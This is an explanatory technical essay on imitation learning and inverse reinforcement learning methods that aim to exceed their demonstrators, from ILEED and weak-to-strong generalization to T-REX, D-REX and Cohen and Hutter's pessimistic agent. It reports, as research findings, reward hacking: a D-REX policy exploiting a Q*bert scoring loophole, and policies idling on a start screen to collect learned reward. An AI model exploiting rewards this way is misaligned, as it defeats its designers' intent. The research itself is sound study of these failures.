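$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_a(x)$ is the average reward that $a$ earns on question $x$ and $g_a(x)$ is $a$'s share of the data on it. In words, people must tend to supply more of the data where they are better. This isn't enough by itself. The condition can also hold when $a$ is better at everything, and then any copying of $b$ does harm.

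In the fictional world, experts who each knew only 1% of the facts could together train a model to near-perfect accuracy, provided there were enough of them and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

If the data don't already favour the right people, the designers can try to work out who they are. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduce a method for this called ILEED. Other methods infer a reward from a ranking of the demonstrations, or use scores to select the top share of them. ILEED needs only to know which demonstrator produced which example. It assumes that demonstrator $i$ acts according to

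$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal{A}|},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions and $\rho_i(s)$, between 0 and 1, is the demonstrator's expertise in state $s$. With four actions, one of them best, a demonstrator whose expertise is 0.6 takes the best action 70% of the time. Training adjusts the expertise levels and the estimate of $\pi^*$ together until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. If most demonstrators agree in some state and one seems to act at random there, that one gets a low expertise level and has little influence on the policy. Setting every level to 1 gives ordinary behavioural cloning.

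ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. The settings included grid-world puzzles, chess endgames and a task in which a robot arm fits a square nut onto a rod. The comparison is with other training methods, so it doesn't measure how often ILEED beat its demonstrators.

One experiment by Beliaev and colleagues does make that comparison. It used three grid-world tasks in a row and three simulated demonstrators, each expert at a different task. On the other two tasks, each demonstrator acted well only some of the time and otherwise moved at random. The scores are averages over the three tasks.

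| How often demonstrators act well outside their speciality | Best demonstrator | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.89 |

ILEED outperforms the best demonstrator when the demonstrators' strengths differ sharply, but does slightly worse when all of them are fairly good at everything. In the second case, combining their strengths adds too little to offset errors in estimating their expertise.

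The method also treats lack of skill as randomness. But people often make the same mistake every time, and if several demonstrators share a bad habit, ILEED may well score their consistency as expertise. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model of poor performance is simple and leave other kinds to future work.

Neither voting nor selection helps with a question that no demonstrator can answer. Suppose one expert knows which town a person was born in, another knows which country the town is in, and nobody knows both facts. Abreu and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter language model on questions that require combining such facts. Its training data included 80,000 examples of two-step facts where a single expert knew both steps. The model correctly answered 34% of the questions that needed two experts, compared with 20% for a baseline that used only simple associations between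 names. It answered more questions correctly when trained on more examples of combining facts, but the experts' knowledge limits how many such examples exist.

Accuracy rose to over 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate fact before answering. This step splits a question that no single source could answer into two questions, each of which some source could answer. The model outperforms every individual source this way, but only by recombining what the sources knew. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

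### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A demonstrator can also be less capable than the model that learns from it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. Many of the labels were wrong, and nothing in the training data showed which. The experiment tested whether GPT-4 would copy the mistakes or outperform its supervisor.

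They measured the outcome by the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{student}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}}.$$

Here $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the supervisor's performance, $P_{\text{student}}$ is the strong model's performance when trained on the supervisor's labels, and $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ is its performance when trained on correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student only matched its supervisor. Computing the PGR requires correct labels, so nobody can compute it for a task beyond all available experts.

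On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a loss term that encourages confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) places the student's typical performance between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so well above its supervisor and well below what GPT-4 could do.

Results were much worse for reward modelling, where the model learns to score a chatbot's replies. This is a serious weakness, because reward modelling is close to what designers need when they train a system on human judgements of quality. None of the methods worked consistently across settings. Burns and colleagues present them as proofs of concept and don't recommend deploying them.

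The student, GPT-4, probably beat the labels it learned from because its earlier training had already given it most of the skills the tasks need, and it mainly learned from the labels which of those skills to use. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) offers a theory along these lines. Under its assumptions, the student's gain in accuracy roughly equals its *misfit*, which is how much it disagrees with the supervisor after training. A student that reproduces every label, mistakes included, has no misfit and gains nothing. Disagreement helps only where the supervisor is wrong, so a trainer can't simply maximise it.

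It's unclear how well these results carry over to human supervisors. Typical human mistakes appear many times in human writing, so a model trained on huge amounts of it may reproduce them more easily than it does GPT-2's errors. If so, the student could predict the supervisor's mistakes along with the correct answers, and the gain would shrink. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* also lists using several specialised weak supervisors as an open problem. Using several supervisors would again raise the problem ILEED tries to solve, which is deciding whom to trust on which question.

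### Amplifying the demonstrator and copying the result

People do better work when they have more time, capable assistants or a chance to try several options. *Amplification* means giving the demonstrator such resources. *Distillation* means training a model to produce the amplified result in one step. If the model then helps the demonstrator with harder tasks, the cycle can repeat.

Silver and colleagues' self-taught Go program uses search for amplification. Its network suggests moves, and a search through possible continuations usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then makes the network predict the move found by the search, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

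In other tasks, the assistants can be copies of the model itself. Suppose, for example, that a person can answer a question about ten pages of text in one sitting, and that a model $M_0$ imitates the person on this task with an error rate of 1%. The new task is to decide whether anything in a 200-page contract allows the supplier to raise prices. One round goes as follows.

1. The person divides the contract into 20 parts of ten pages and writes a question about each.
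2. Twenty copies of $M_0$ each answer one question.
3. The person reads the 20 answers and writes an overall answer.
4. The engineers repeat this for many contracts and train a new model, $M_1$, to predict the overall answer directly from the contract.

$M_1$ does in one step what previously took the person and 20 copies. In the next round, 20 copies of $M_1$ can each take a 200-page document, so the person can handle 4,000 pages. The model soon does far more than the person could in one sitting. The training is still imitation, and the improvement comes from the extra computation and the way the person divides up the work.

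Errors can build up quickly, though. Let $e_k$ be the error rate of the model after $k$ rounds, and let $h$ be the chance that the person's final step or the training adds a mistake. If the copies err independently and one wrong part spoils the overall answer, then

$$e_{k+1} = 1 - (1-h)(1-e_k)^{20}.$$

With $e_0$ at 1% and $h$ at 0.2%, the error rate is 18% after one round and 98% after two. Checking can prevent this increase. If three copies answer each question and the person takes the majority answer, a part is wrong with probability $3e_k^2 - 2e_k^3$, which replaces $e_k$ in the formula.

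| Round | Pages covered | One copy per part, $h$ = 0.2% | Three copies per part, $h$ = 0.2% | Three copies per part, $h$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 200 | 18% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 98% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 80,000 | Over 99% | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 1.6 million | Over 99% | 0.3% | 12% |

With the lower value of $h$, checking removes errors faster than new ones appear. With the higher value, the error rate rises slowly at first and then quickly, reaching 56% in the fifth round. A trainer who stopped checking after two rounds might think the process was working.

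The error rates in the columns with three copies are also too low, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If they always did, three answers would be no better than one, and the error rates would match those in the first of the three columns. A misleading passage in a document could fool all the copies at once, and their answers could then mislead the person. The next model would learn the person's wrong conclusion. Go has some protection against this because the rules determine who won each game and bad moves tend to lose, but there is no comparable check on conclusions about the contract.

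Some tasks don't divide into pieces that a person can handle in one sitting. A proof that depends on one new idea may not get easier when 20 assistants each work on part of it. The amplified system may also behave worse than the person in charge of it, because large organisations sometimes do things that none of their members would choose. Designers can also ask the amplified person to judge a model's answers instead of supplying answers to copy, which makes approval the training signal.

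### Learning in new territory

Someone who spends twenty years in a field may end up with ideas that nobody had when they started. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Steven Byrnes argues that imitation can copy what a person knows at one moment but not how that knowledge grows. He says this doesn't show that language models are unintelligent or can't reach superintelligence.

Byrnes's main example is a program that learns an Atari game from scratch, improving steadily as it changes its own parameters over a million steps. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is then trained to predict the program's moves throughout this history, and its parameters are frozen. To keep improving as the program would, the frozen network would have to reproduce the effect of millions of parameter changes using only its temporary internal activity. An ideal learner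 that considered every computable process could find the program's learning algorithm and run it, but Byrnes thinks a real transformer can't. He says that in practice the only way to know what a large learning algorithm will end up doing is to run it, and that a system which does so is no longer doing imitation learning.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to new fields of knowledge. He predicts that a language model whose training data contain no linear algebra, given a linear algebra textbook as part of its input, couldn't solve difficult problems that go beyond the book. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and the network has only a limited number of layers in which to build each idea on the last. A human student would also be confused on the first day, but study changes the student's brain, and after some weeks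 the same sentences make sense. Byrnes says that nobody has run this experiment.

The most direct reply is that a model can write notes to itself. Each note feeds back into the first layer, so a long chain of reasoning can contain far more successive steps than the network has layers. Byrnes answers that the notes are just more textbook, which the network has to make sense of from scratch each time it produces another word. One critic in the discussion under his post doubts that this is always so, because a model could learn to write explanations that suit its own early layers, and to look for another explanation when one doesn't help. The critic concedes that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning may teach it better than imitation. A skill learned through reinforcement learning wouldn't count as a gain from imitation alone.

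Another commenter accepts the limit but attributes it to the transformer architecture. A network with $D$ layers can carry out at most roughly $D$ successive learning updates in one pass, regardless of its input length or how it was trained. A network with a suitable lasting memory might learn for much longer, and imitation might be enough to train it. If this is right, Byrnes's title is too broad, although his conclusion would still hold for imitators built from ordinary transformers.

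A third commenter cited experimental evidence from *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, in which a network learns to imitate another agent's learning history and then, with its parameters frozen, appears to learn new control tasks. In one graph, the imitator improves faster than the agent it copied. Byrnes objected that this could happen because the imitator had seen how the agent eventually played, and the commenter agreed that the graph didn't settle the matter. The commenter still thought the results on new tasks might settle it, but was less confident than before. Byrnes suggested that a better test would be to cut off the training data well before the agent has finished improving and see whether the imitator goes on to outperform everything in its data.

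It is also hard to tell how much new learning a task requires. A commenter noted that ten years ago the same argument might have seemed to rule out models that work for eight hours on an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that a person who had read as much code as these models have could do such work by recombining what they already knew, without learning anything new. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the objection harder to test, since almost any success might be explained afterwards as recombination. The objection is strongest for tasks that require knowledge the demonstrators don't have.

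Engineers could instead let the model's parameters keep changing. Iterated distillation does this by training the model in each round on results that its predecessor couldn't produce in one step. Byrnes expects that a closed system of language models could never get useful new concepts into its own parameters this way. That prediction doesn't apply to systems in which a person with real expertise takes part in every round. If the updates come from an objective other than imitation, such as a score for job performance, the system may well keep learning for years, but Cohen and Hutter's safety argument for pure imitators would no longer apply to it.

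## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) uses demonstrations to infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. The designers first look for a reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour, then use ordinary RL to train a policy to maximise that reward. The policy can improve on the demonstrator in this second stage. For example, if a driver wants to get home quickly without hitting anything but has slow reactions, a policy with faster reactions may achieve both aims better than the driver.

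In the classical version, the designers choose some *features*, which are measurable properties of a state such as speed or distance from the next car. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, and the unknown part is the list of weights $w$. The expected return of a policy is then

$$J_w(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

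The vector $\mu(\pi)$ contains the total amount of each feature that the policy collects, with later amounts counting for less. Two policies with the same totals have the same return, whatever the weights are.

### Why many rewards fit the same data

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstrations. Less trivial rewards can also fit perfectly and still leave out most of what matters. Suppose a driver always takes the motorway, never the country road or the road with the collapsed bridge. A reward of 1 for the motorway and 0 for the other two explains every choice, but it doesn't favour the country road over the collapsed bridge when the motorway is closed. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) uses a three-action task of this kind to prove that such cases exist. It also cites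 earlier proofs that observation alone can't identify the correct reward, whether or not the demonstrator is optimal.

Most IRL methods narrow the choice by assuming that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Brown, Goo and colleagues consider this assumption a critical flaw in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). If a driver habitually brakes too late, a reward that rates the driver as near-optimal must rate late braking highly, and a policy that maximises this reward will brake late too.

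An early algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng shows the cap very clearly. It finds a policy whose feature totals match the expert's, which guarantees a similar return under any weights:

$$|J^*(\hat\pi) - J^*(\pi_E)| \le \epsilon.$$

The absolute value means that the learner can't do much worse than the expert, but can't do much better either.

### Syed and Schapire's guarantee

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove the upper limit by using one more piece of knowledge. The designers define each feature so that more of it is never bad, which means that no weight is negative. The weights also add up to 1. The learner then plays a game against an imaginary opponent. The learner chooses a policy $\psi$, which may be a random mixture of several policies, and the opponent chooses the weights that make $\psi$ look worst in comparison with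 the expert. The value of the game is

$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\,\min_{w}\,\big[w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\big].$$

This value can't be negative. For any fixed weights there is an optimal policy, which does at least as well as the expert, and the minimax theorem shows that the learner loses nothing by having to move before the opponent. With enough demonstrations, the learned policy satisfies, with high probability,

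$$J^*(\psi) \ge J^*(\pi_E) + v^* - \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ allows for limited data, imperfect planning and features that don't fully capture the true reward.

In an invented example with two features, speed and safety, the expert's totals are 0.5 and 0.6. The available policies are a fast one with totals of 0.9 and 0.4 and a careful one with totals of 0.6 and 0.9. The careful policy beats the expert by 0.1 on speed and 0.3 on safety. Using the fast policy a quarter of the time and the careful one otherwise gives average totals of 0.675 and 0.775, which are both 0.175 above the expert's. So $v^*$ is 0.175, and the mixture beats the expert by that much whatever the true weights are. Matching the expert's features would instead aim for exactly 0.5 and 0.6.

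To find the mixture, the algorithm starts with equal weights on the features and computes the best policy for those weights. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert, computes a new best policy, and repeats. The final mixture is a random choice among all the policies computed.

If the designers don't know whether a feature is good or bad, they can include both the feature and its negative. Then any departure from the expert's totals counts against the learner on one of the two, so $v^*$ falls to zero and the learner just mimics the expert. Any improvement on the expert therefore depends on what the designers know about the features.

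In Syed and Schapire's experiment, for example, a simulated car drives through traffic on a three-lane highway, and the features reward speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Demonstrator | Demonstrator's driving | Feature matching | Syed and Schapire's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Fast, 0.5 collisions per second |
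| Slow, tries to crash and leave the road | Slow, 2.23 collisions per second | Slow, 2.23 collisions per second | Medium speed, no collisions |
| None | – | – | Medium speed, no collisions |

The learner did as well with no demonstrator as with one who was trying to crash, so the bad demonstrations apparently contributed nothing. The fast demonstrator changed the result, though not obviously for the better. The learner has to keep up with the demonstrator in case speed is all that matters, so it accepts collisions that it would avoid without a demonstrator.

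### T-REX: learning from a ranking

Designers often can't list the right features, let alone say which are good. Brown, Goo and colleagues get similar information from a ranking of the demonstrations. In their method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), someone orders the demonstrations from worst to best, and a neural network learns a reward function that gives the better ones a higher total reward. The function only has to fit the ranking, so none of the demonstrations has to be optimal under it.

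For each pair in which $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, training reduces the loss

$$-\log\frac{e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}},$$

where $\hat R(\tau)$ is the sum of the learned rewards over a trajectory. If the better attempt has a total of 2 and the worse one a total of 1, the loss is 0.31. With the totals the other way round, it is 1.31. To get thousands of pairs from a few demonstrations, T-REX compares short random fragments and labels each pair by the ranks of the full trajectories. Some of these labels are wrong, since a poor attempt can contain a good stretch. Ordinary RL then maximises the learned reward.

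Ranking rules out the all-zero reward immediately, because that reward scores every attempt the same. Each further comparison removes more candidates. Under the simplifying assumptions in Brown, Goo and Niekum's analysis, a random comparison eliminates about half of the remaining wrong weightings, so seven comparisons eliminate more than 99%. Real comparisons probably eliminate fewer. For example, if all the demonstrators drive on the same side of the road, ranking their trips can't show that the side matters.

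Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on Atari games and on simulated robots that had to run forward as fast as possible. For the robots, the demonstrations came from an RL agent early in its training, and the learner saw only the worst of them, as few as nine in some tests. Across the benchmarks, T-REX often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration. *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020) reports that it beat the demonstrator in seven of eight Atari games. The main robot tests ranked the demonstrations by true return, which is more reliable than most human rankings. But T-REX also tolerated substantial ranking errors, and it could learn from a novice's attempts ranked in the order they happened, assuming that the novice was improving.

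### D-REX: producing the ranking automatically

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), the method in Brown, Goo and Niekum's paper, needs no human ranking. It works as follows.

1. The engineers train a policy on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. They run the cloned policy at several noise levels. At a noise level of 25%, for example, it takes a random action a quarter of the time.
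3. They rank the resulting trajectories by noise level, with the least noisy at the top.
4. They use T-REX to learn a reward from this ranking.
5. They train a new policy on the learned reward with ordinary RL.

The idea is that noise damages whatever the demonstrator was doing well. A feature that becomes rarer as the noise increases is probably good, one that becomes more common is probably bad, and one that doesn't change probably doesn't matter.

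This requires a cloned policy that is clearly better than random, and performance that worsens as noise increases. In the tests, average performance did fall almost steadily with noise. The supporting proof is weaker evidence, because its main part assumes that states are independent of one another and that each has only one right action. Noise also disrupts bad habits along with skills, a problem that a steady decline in performance wouldn't reveal. If the driver always brakes late, late braking becomes rarer as noise increases, and the learned reward may favour it.

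Brown and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for surpassing the demonstrator. Let $e(s)$ be the difference between the true and the learned reward in state $s$, and let $\lVert e\rVert_\infty$ be its largest size in any state. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward, $\hat\pi$ the learned policy and $J^*(\mathcal{D})$ the average true return of the demonstrations. If the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1, then $\hat\pi$ beats the demonstrations' average whenever

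$$J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\mathcal{D}) \;>\; \lVert\mu(\pi^*) - \mu(\hat\pi)\rVert_\infty + \frac{2\lVert e\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

In words, the demonstrations must fall short of the best possible return by more than the combined size of two errors. The first is the largest difference between the feature totals of the learned policy and those of the best policy, $\pi^*$. The second is the error in the reward, added up over the task. If RL finds the best possible policy for the learned reward, the first error can be dropped from the condition. That policy scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ on the learned reward, so only errors in the reward can make it worse than $\pi^*$ on the true reward.

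Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.99 and that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the highest possible return is 100. If RL succeeds completely and the inferred reward is never wrong by more than 0.01, the learner is sure to beat any demonstrator who falls short of the best return by more than 2. With errors of up to 0.1, the shortfall must exceed 20, so the guarantee covers only fairly poor demonstrators. With errors of up to 0.5, the shortfall would have to exceed 100, which is impossible. The condition is hard to check in practice because $\lVert e\rVert_\infty$ covers every state, including those that no demonstration reached.

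In the experiments, D-REX learned from one demonstration for each of two simulated robots and from ten for each of seven Atari games. The demonstrators were partly trained RL agents. For the games, Brown and colleagues also trained a policy on a reward of 1 for every step, to check whether D-REX had learned anything more than to keep playing as long as possible.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
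|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (robot) | 1,168 | 2,072 | – |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 188 | 973 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, but did far worse than the demonstrator in Pong. Its average gain over the best demonstration was 39% across the games other than Q\*bert, including the loss in Pong.

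The score in Q\*bert came from a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. Exploiting the loophole counts as a success if the game score is the true return, but a designer who wanted the game played as intended would call it reward hacking. The learned reward led to the loophole even though D-REX never had access to the score.

The last column shows that D-REX did better than the constant reward in every game except Pong, so it learned more than how to survive. But the constant reward also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, so beating the demonstrator in those games is weak evidence that D-REX inferred the demonstrator's aims.

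The D-REX figures also somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. Brown and colleagues trained three policies for each task and reported the one with the best true return. Someone with only the learned reward couldn't choose a policy that way, and would often end up with a worse one.

### Exploring beyond the demonstrations

ILDE, the method in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, is designed to find better behaviour in states that the demonstrator never reached. It trains the policy on the sum of three rewards. The first is an imitation reward, which is high when a *discriminator*, a network trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, has difficulty telling them apart. The second is a curiosity reward, which is high when a model trained on the demonstrations fails to predict what the environment does. The third is an exploration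 bonus, which is high in states unlike the others in the latest batch.

ILDE achieved its high scores on the six Atari games with demonstrations that covered only a tenth of the expert's play before the first lost life. But removing the imitation reward lowered the average score only from 5.33 to 4.71 times the expert's, and the policy still beat the expert in five games instead of all six. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from seeking novelty. The curiosity reward uses the demonstrations mainly as something to move away from.

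ILDE assumes a task that rewards novelty, as is acknowledged in the paper. Arcade games often do, because a player usually has to play well to see new parts of the game. The gains were smaller on four simulated robot tasks. On one walking task, ILDE scored 998, compared with 997 for an earlier method that used only the curiosity reward. For a task like driving a bus, a policy that seeks surprises could be much worse than the demonstrator. The paper's theoretical guarantee doesn't help here, because it applies to a different version of ILDE that needs too much computation to run at scale.

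### Meeting the demonstrator's own standard

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, assume only that each demonstration was good enough for the person who gave it. Demonstrators needn't be near-optimal or all want the same thing. Each person's standard may change with experience, tiredness or the weather. The method, MinSubFI, is designed to meet that standard, even though it is unknown, by doing well enough on every relevant cost.

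The designers list costs $f_k$, such as a lunar lander's distance from the landing pad and how fast it spins. For an attempt $\xi$ by the learner and a demonstration $\tilde\xi$, the *subdominance* is

$$\sum_k \max\big\{0,\; \alpha_k\,\big(f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde\xi)\big) + 1\big\}.$$

This sum is zero only if the learner beats the demonstration on every cost by at least $1/\alpha_k$. Suppose $\alpha_k$ is 2 for distance and the demonstrator lands 3 metres from the pad. If the learner lands 2 metres away, distance adds nothing to the sum. If it lands 2.8 metres away, distance adds 0.6, because the improvement of 0.2 metres is smaller than the required margin of 0.5 metres.

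An attempt with zero subdominance meets any standard that the full demonstration met, as long as the standard never favours higher costs. This guarantee applies to each demonstration separately, whereas Syed and Schapire's concerns the demonstrator's average. MinSubFI uses RL to minimise the average subdominance. Demonstrations that the learner already beats by the full margin stop affecting training, so the better ones have more influence.

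Shah and colleagues tested several versions on five simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations each from partly trained agents. The main version, which keeps practising in the simulator, beat the demonstrations' average true return on all five tasks but beat the best demonstration on only two. The researchers also measured how often an attempt was at least as good as a demonstration on every listed cost. The main version's attempts met this standard between 1.03 and 2.64 times as often as a randomly chosen demonstration did. Some older imitation methods had higher rates on three of the tasks but did very badly on others.

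T-REX almost never passed this test. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, it kept the pole upright almost perfectly, but the cart moved from side to side far more than in the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues attribute such results to optimising a learned cost function so hard that the policy improves a few features and neglects the rest.

They also collected lunar landing demonstrations from human non-experts, which had an average return of 173. The main version of MinSubFI reached 193, a modest improvement, while all five competing methods had negative returns. The best human landing scored 303.

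The designers still have to list the costs and know that lower is better. Syed and Schapire's method requires much the same knowledge. Shah and colleagues tried a version that learns its own costs from comparisons between demonstrations. It had the best return on a walking task, at 2,592. In lunar landing with simulated demonstrators, it met or beat demonstrations on the hand-written costs more often than any other method, yet its average return was −269, compared with 113 for the demonstrations. A method can therefore do well on the listed costs and still perform badly if the list leaves out something essential.

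### Where the learned reward is least reliable

Demonstrations and rankings show how good some states are relative to others, but only for the states they contain. For other states, the learned reward depends on how the network happens to generalise. RL then searches for the policy with the highest learned reward, and that policy often visits states far from the data.

A hypothetical robot carries drinks at a speed $v$ between 0 and 10. Its true return is $10v - v^2$, because it delivers more drinks at higher speeds but also spills more. Demonstrations at speeds of 1, 2 and 3 have true returns of 9, 16 and 21. A learned reward of $3 + 6v$ ranks these demonstrations correctly and is within 1 of each true return.

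| Speed | True return | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 16 | 15 |
| 3 | 21 | 21 |
| 5 | 25 | 33 |
| 10 | 0 | 63 |

The policy that maximises the learned reward always moves at speed 10, and its true return is lower than that of the worst demonstration. The learned reward looked accurate on all the available data, but its error is largest at speed 10.

Brown and colleagues had a similar problem while developing D-REX. The learned reward often gave a small positive amount for staying alive, and some policies stayed at the start screen and collected it indefinitely. They fixed this by adding recordings of a player who does nothing, ranked below everything else. But the fix relied on somebody noticing the behaviour and knowing it was wrong.

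Testing the learned reward on play that is better than the demonstrations doesn't rule out such failures. Brown and colleagues ran this test with agents that had trained for longer on the true score, and in most tasks the learned reward predicted the agents' returns fairly well. But training on the learned reward pushes a policy towards states that this reward overrates, which those agents had no incentive to visit.

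A few more demonstrations may not help either. In the constructed example with four strategies, the demonstrator uses D, which interferes with the check, one time in 1,000. A set of 20 demonstrations has a 98% chance of not including D, and then no ranking of them can show that D is bad. Designers can instead optimise for the worst case among the rewards that fit the data, or limit how far the policy departs from the demonstrator. If the robot that carries drinks could go no faster than 4, it would still beat every demonstration, with a true return of 24.

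## Optimising a reward pessimistically

The designers of the drinks robot could have kept several rewards that fit the demonstrations instead of one. The learned reward $3 + 6v$ and the true reward $10v - v^2$ both fit. At speed 10 they give 63 and 0, so the worst case is 0. At speed 5 they give 33 and 25, so the worst case is 25, which is higher than at any other speed. A robot trained to maximise the worst-case reward would therefore move at speed 5. This is also the best speed under the true reward, and the designers would not need to know which reward was right to train the robot this way.

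Pessimism can cover uncertainty about both the reward and how the world works. How well it works depends heavily on which possibilities the designers include.

### An agent that plans for the worst case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that learns while it acts, without practice runs or resets, and receives a reward at every step. The demonstrator's role is filled by a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that chooses an action whenever the agent asks.

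The agent keeps a set of *world-models*. Each is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given the next action and everything that has happened so far. At each step the agent does the following.

1. It updates the weight of each world-model by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted the latest observation and reward well gain weight.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps them, from the top down, until their combined weight exceeds a share $\beta$ that the designers choose.
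3. It finds the policy whose lowest expected return among the models it kept is as high as possible.
4. It either takes that policy's next action or lets the mentor choose.

If $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models it keeps, the policy in the third step is

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^{\pi}_{\nu},$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if the world works as model $\nu$ predicts. In this invented example, the agent has three models and two plans, and values run from 0 to 1.

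| World-model | Weight | Value of the familiar plan | Value of the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Second | 36% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Third | 4% | 0.6 | 0 |

An ordinary agent would average over the models, expect 0.83 from the new plan and choose it. With $\beta$ at 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps only the first two models. The new plan is worth at least 0.8 under both, so the agent also chooses it. With $\beta$ at 0.99, the agent keeps all three models. The new plan's worst value is then 0, so the agent stays with the familiar plan.

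An agent this cautious might never find out what else is possible, so it needs the mentor to show it. To decide whether to ask, it draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor takes the step. Suppose the agent's worst-case value is 0.6, the mentor's value is 0.9, and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. The agent then has a 15% chance of asking. It also asks whenever its worst-case value is 0, meaning every plan might earn nothing.

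### What Cohen and Hutter prove

Two of the main results are about performance. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy and $\theta_t$ the probability of asking at step $t$. With probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{\pi^\beta}_{\mu} - V^{\pi^m}_{\mu}\big] \ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta_t \to 0.$$

In words, the agent's own policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the agent asks for help less and less.

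The third result is about safety and applies to any event $E$ that hasn't happened yet, such as the release of a toxic gas. The agent's world-models include a twin of the true model that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts a reward of 0 for ever. No observation before $E$ can distinguish the two models, so until then the twin's weight stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent will probably always keep the twin. Any plan that begins by causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses another plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of 0, asks the mentor.

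If $w_E$ is the twin's weight at the start, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

The main attraction of this approach is that the designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. But they have to set $\beta$ high enough. If $w_E$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999999. The guarantee also covers only one event at a time. For 1,000 events with the same starting weight, the bounds on the chance of failure add up to more than 100%, so this $\beta$ doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids them all. Leaving the mentor in charge for a long time at the start helps, as it does for Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator, because the twin's weight rises with the true model's.

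If the mentor causes $E$ even once, the event has a precedent, and the result no longer rules out the agent causing it too.

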